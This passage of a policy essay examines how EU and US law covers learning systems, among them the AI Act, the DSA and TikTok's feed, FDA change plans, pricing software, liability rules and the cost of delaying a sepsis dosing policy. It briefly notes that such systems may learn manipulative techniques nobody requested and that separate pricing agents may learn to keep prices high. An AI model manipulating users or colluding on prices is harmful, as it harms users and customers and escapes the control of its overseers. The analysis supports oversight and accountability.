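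For many high-risk uses, including those in employment, providers check their own compliance. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43* sets out this procedure, called internal control, which involves no outside body. Medical devices instead follow the assessment procedure in EU device law, which requires manufacturers to weigh risks against benefits to patients.

A "substantial modification" to a high-risk system requires a new assessment. If every policy update counted as one, a system updated as often as Cursor's would need a new assessment every few hours. The European Commission's text of *Recital 128* therefore exempts changes to systems that learn after release if the provider planned them in advance and the original assessment covered them. *Article 43.4*, as reproduced by myctrl.tools, also requires the provider to describe the changes in the technical documentation.

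This exception is hard to apply to RL because engineers can plan how a system will learn but can't predict exactly what policy it will learn. The provider of a sepsis system could commit to retraining it monthly on the same measurements, keeping every dose within a fixed range and releasing only versions that pass a set test. Adding a new drug would then fall outside the plan. But a plan only to "improve the reward" would cover almost any change, so assessors should require limits on the system's behaviour as well as a description of its training.

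Article 15 of the AI Act, which appears in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, also requires developers to reduce the risk that a learning system's biased outputs will influence its later inputs. This requirement fits a system that trains on data its own policy produced, but it is less clear whether it covers exogenous feedback.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the AI Act's main high-risk duties in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system put on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If regulators treat learning as part of the original design,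 a policy released in 2027 could change a great deal without triggering these duties.

A ban in force since February 2025 prohibits AI that uses manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, whatever the system's benefits. It applies whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect, which matters for RL because a system may discover manipulative techniques that nobody asked for. However, the ban refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques, so a company could dispute whether it covers those the software found by trial and error.

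### The Digital Services Act and addictive design

Large feeds mostly fall under another EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA). Its strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that Article 34 requires these platforms to assess the risks their design creates, and Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. Regulators don't have to show that a feed uses RL. Under the July amendment, these assessments are also the starting point for checking whether AI built into such platforms complies with the AI Act.

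The DSA does not require a platform to show that its benefits exceed its harms. A platform can still cite those benefits to argue that a measure is not "proportionate" because users would lose more from it than they would gain in protection.

In its first preliminary findings on TikTok's design, published in February 2026, the European Commission said the company's risk assessment disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It also thought users could dismiss the screen-time tools too easily. It said TikTok needed to change its basic design, for instance by phasing out infinite scroll, adding effective breaks and adapting its recommender. In July, the Commission reached preliminary findings against Instagram and Facebook as well (Euronews, *EU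 demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*, 2026).

In its findings of 6 November 2026, the Commission objects that when someone interacts with videos about sadness or body image, TikTok's feed recommends more of them. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials called this their first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender. They said TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments but had failed to analyse them properly or set appropriate safeguards. If they are right, requiring the company to assess its own risks was not enough.

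TikTok rejects both sets of findings, calling the February findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026) and the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). The findings are preliminary, and a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

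The Commission based its February findings on TikTok's internal documents, published research and interviews with experts. Its summary includes no estimate of how many people the design harmed or how much a different design would help. This evidence is enough to accuse a company of assessing its risks badly, especially when the company holds the data, but it is a weaker basis for choosing a particular redesign. TikTok could test the Commission's suggestions on randomly chosen users and measure night-time use as well as engagement.

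### Planned changes to medical software

US law is more explicit about benefits. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act directs the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to weigh a medical device's probable benefit to health against its probable risk of injury or illness. This test is narrower than net social effect, since it may leave out people who never use the device. Many devices also reach the market without a fresh weighing, because the manufacturer shows that the new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one.

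In 2022, Congress allowed manufacturers to seek approval for future changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 on AI software describes what goes into one:

- the changes the manufacturer intends to make
- the methods for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application. The guidance allows automatic updates but favours a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Monthly retraining of a sepsis policy within fixed dose limits might qualify, but letting the policy try new drug combinations on patients probably would not.

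The FDA's system has an advantage over the EU's exception for planned learning because a public agency reviews the plan and the plan must discuss benefits. Some hospital software avoids FDA review because Congress exempted certain programs that advise clinicians, provided the clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation. A policy that recommends a dose without an intelligible reason is unlikely to meet that condition.

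### Pricing algorithms

US law on pricing algorithms mostly concerns agreements between competitors. The Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn price-fixing without weighing its benefits, but they judge many other agreements under the *rule of reason*, which compares the harm to competition with the benefits. If separate RL agents learn to keep prices high, as they did in simulations, there may be no agreement, and customers could pay cartel prices without anyone breaking this part of the law.

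Enforcement has concentrated on shared software and data. In 2024, the Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to competing landlords. Under a settlement announced in November 2025, RealPage agreed not to use competitors' current private data when recommending rents, and to train its models only on data at least a year old. It paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing. A federal appeals court had already shown the limits of this approach in August 2025, when it rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had all licensed the same pricing software. The hotels had made their own pricing decisions, and the software did not pool their confidential data.

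States have gone further. Since January 2026, California has prohibited using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing another business into adopting the algorithm's prices. New York has banned software that coordinates rents among landlords. It also requires many businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price.

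None of these laws requires a company to show that its pricing system does more good than harm. The laws also apply more easily to shared software than to agents that learn separately.

### Verdicts and settlements

American plaintiffs have sued platforms under product liability, negligence and consumer protection law. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for what users post, so plaintiffs challenge features the platforms designed themselves, such as autoplay and infinite scroll.

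In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said their apps had addicted her as a child. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in the state's case over children's safety on its platforms.

In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of a lawsuit against Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, go ahead over a 14-year-old's suicide. She declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle that case and several others, so no jury decided whether the chatbot's design was defective.

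To decide whether a company took reasonable care, a jury in a negligence case weighs how likely and how serious the harm was against the cost of preventing it. But the jury in Los Angeles heard about one woman's injuries. Its verdict is evidence that the companies failed her, but little evidence of whether their feeds do more harm than good across all users.

### What outsiders can inspect

Researchers can learn a lot about a platform without its permission. The team that audited Twitter and the team that moved hostile posts down on X each used a browser extension, but neither could see the company's own long-term experiments.

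The DSA gives approved researchers the right to request internal data from very large platforms to study risks in the EU. The procedure opened in October 2025. A national regulator vets each application, and the platform can ask for changes to protect security or trade secrets. The DSA also requires these platforms to share public data with researchers, and in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access.

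This right covers data but not experiments, so a researcher who receives a platform's logs faces the usual problem of confounding unless the platform happened to randomise what people saw. Regulators could make the right much more useful by securing access to the results of past randomised tests, including unpublished ones. The right also does not cover hospitals or the many dispatch and pricing systems outside very large platforms.

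Very large platforms must also pay for an independent audit every year. The DSA bars auditors who have recently done other work for the platform on the matters they audit, and it prohibits fees that depend on the result. But the platform chooses its auditor, and the audit covers compliance with the DSA, so a platform could pass even if no one has estimated its net effect.

AI companies began giving evaluators inside access in 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. When METR assessed how fast Anthropic's models were improving, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes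 agreements with METR and three other organisations that let OpenAI redact confidential information and request delays.

These evaluators can see things that no outside researcher could. But the companies set the terms of access, so an evaluator who wants to keep that access has a reason to avoid offending them. The evaluators also concentrate on dangerous capabilities and safety, so their work doesn't show whether a chatbot leaves its users better off.

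### The developer's duty, tested on a hospital policy

People disagree about who should have the final say. For example, suppose a vendor offers hospitals an RL system that recommends drug doses for sepsis. Past records suggest that it would reduce deaths, but nobody has tested it in a trial.

In Barto's view, the vendor's developers have a duty to manage the risks, as other engineers do. They are best placed to set dose limits, practise switching back to ordinary care, and notice when few records support a recommendation. Gilbert and colleagues want designers of safety-critical systems to become more like civil engineers, with credentials that public authorities certify. An engineer who could lose a licence would have more reason to refuse an unsafe release.

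But engineers cannot determine from technical skill alone how many extra cases of disability are worth one life saved. The vendor's engineers also work for the company that gains from the release. Their duty is a necessary safeguard, since outsiders will miss many technical faults, but it does not let patients help decide what the system is for.

### A public say over the reward

Gilbert and colleagues argue that choosing a reward often amounts to making public policy, so the people it affects should be able to contest it before release. In a hospital, patients and clinicians could help decide whether the reward counts disability as well as survival, and which treatments the system may never recommend. Even experts disagree about such choices, including whether the AI Clinician's reward should include blood pressure.

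They propose using existing branches of law, matching each to one kind of feedback. The last column applies their idea to the hospital.

| Branch of law | Kind of feedback | Use in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust | Control | Stop a dominant vendor from shutting out rivals or dictating how hospitals work |
| Liability | Behavioural | Decide who pays when the system learns a harmful way of dosing |
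| Administrative law | Exogenous | Make a public hospital give reasons when the system changes how it provides care |

Gilbert and colleagues draw on a proposal by the legal scholars Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz for dealing with systems that governments buy. A court would ask whether the system performs a function that traditionally only government performed, whether the state pushed the vendor to act, and whether the state and the vendor were closely entwined. If one of these tests brought the system under the constitution, it could not violate rights that the agency that bought it has to respect. A public hospital and its vendor might meet the third test if they ran the system together, but the first would be hard to meet because private hospitals also treat sepsis.

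Antitrust law is least useful here, unless one vendor supplies most hospitals. Involving the public in choosing the reward is more useful, but consultation cannot establish whether the policy reduces deaths, and people with sepsis are usually too ill to take part. A majority could also choose a reward that serves a small group of patients badly. The public should therefore help set the goal and decide which actions to forbid, while a trial establishes whether the policy meets the goal.

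### Liability after the fact

Some people would let vendors release a system and make them pay for any harm it causes. *Strict liability* would make a vendor pay even if it was careful, while *negligence* would make it pay only if it failed to take reasonable care against harm it could have foreseen. Gilbert and colleagues think Reward Reports would help claimants by acting as "design receipts". If a report showed that the vendor had considered a safer reward and rejected it, the vendor could hardly call the resulting harm unforeseeable. But a vendor that expects lawsuits has a reason to write as little as possible, so using the reports this way works best where the law requires them.

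Proving the cause is harder. Suppose the policy raises the death rate among 1,000 patients from 20% to 25% and saves nobody who would otherwise have died. It has killed 50 people, but 250 patients have died, and nobody can tell which 50 would have lived. For each family, the chance that the policy caused the death is

50 ÷ 250 = 20%

Courts in civil cases usually ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. On these figures alone, every family would lose. The death rate would have to rise above 40% before any of them could win.

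The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, makes such claims somewhat easier. It covers software, and courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it is defective. They can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. Families whose individual claims have only a 20% chance of being right could still lose under that last condition.

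Full liability can also block a beneficial system. Suppose the vendor would earn 2 million, patients would gain 20 million in benefits, and the system would cause 5 million in harm. Society would gain 17 million, but a vendor that had to pay for all the harm would lose 3 million. It would stay out of the market unless hospitals paid it more of what the system was worth.

### The cost of delay

Critics of strict approval rules stress that patients also die while a good treatment awaits approval. Whittlestone and colleagues, by contrast, raise the possibility of holding some RL systems back until people find better ways to oversee them. How much delay is worthwhile depends on how likely the system is to help.

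Suppose the hospitals treat 50,000 sepsis patients a year, and the policy either lowers the death rate by 2 percentage points or raises it by 2. It would then save or cost 1,000 lives a year. The hospitals can use it for five years without a trial, or spend the first year on a trial that gives the right answer and then use the policy for four years only if it works. If p is the chance that the policy is good, the expected number of lives saved is

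release now: 5,000 × (2p − 1)

trial first: 4,000 × p

| Chance that the policy is good | Release now | Trial first |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 2,000 |
| 70% | 2,000 | 2,800 |
| 83% | about 3,330 | about 3,330 |
| 95% | 4,500 | 3,800 |

Immediate release is better only if the hospitals are more than about 83% sure that the policy works. A three-year trial would lower that threshold to about 63%, so the critics are right that slow approval can lead to deaths. The calculation assumes that without a trial nobody would find out that the policy was harmful. That is realistic for a change of 2 percentage points, which doctors at a single hospital could easily mistake for chance.

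Hospitals can reduce the harm from waiting by randomly choosing which of them adopt the policy first, so that half of the patients receive it during the trial year. The vendor should not estimate p, because it profits from a high estimate and because an evaluation from past records can make even a policy of never treating sepsis look good. A regulator or an independent hospital committee could estimate it instead, with access to the vendor's records, including the policies it tried and dropped.
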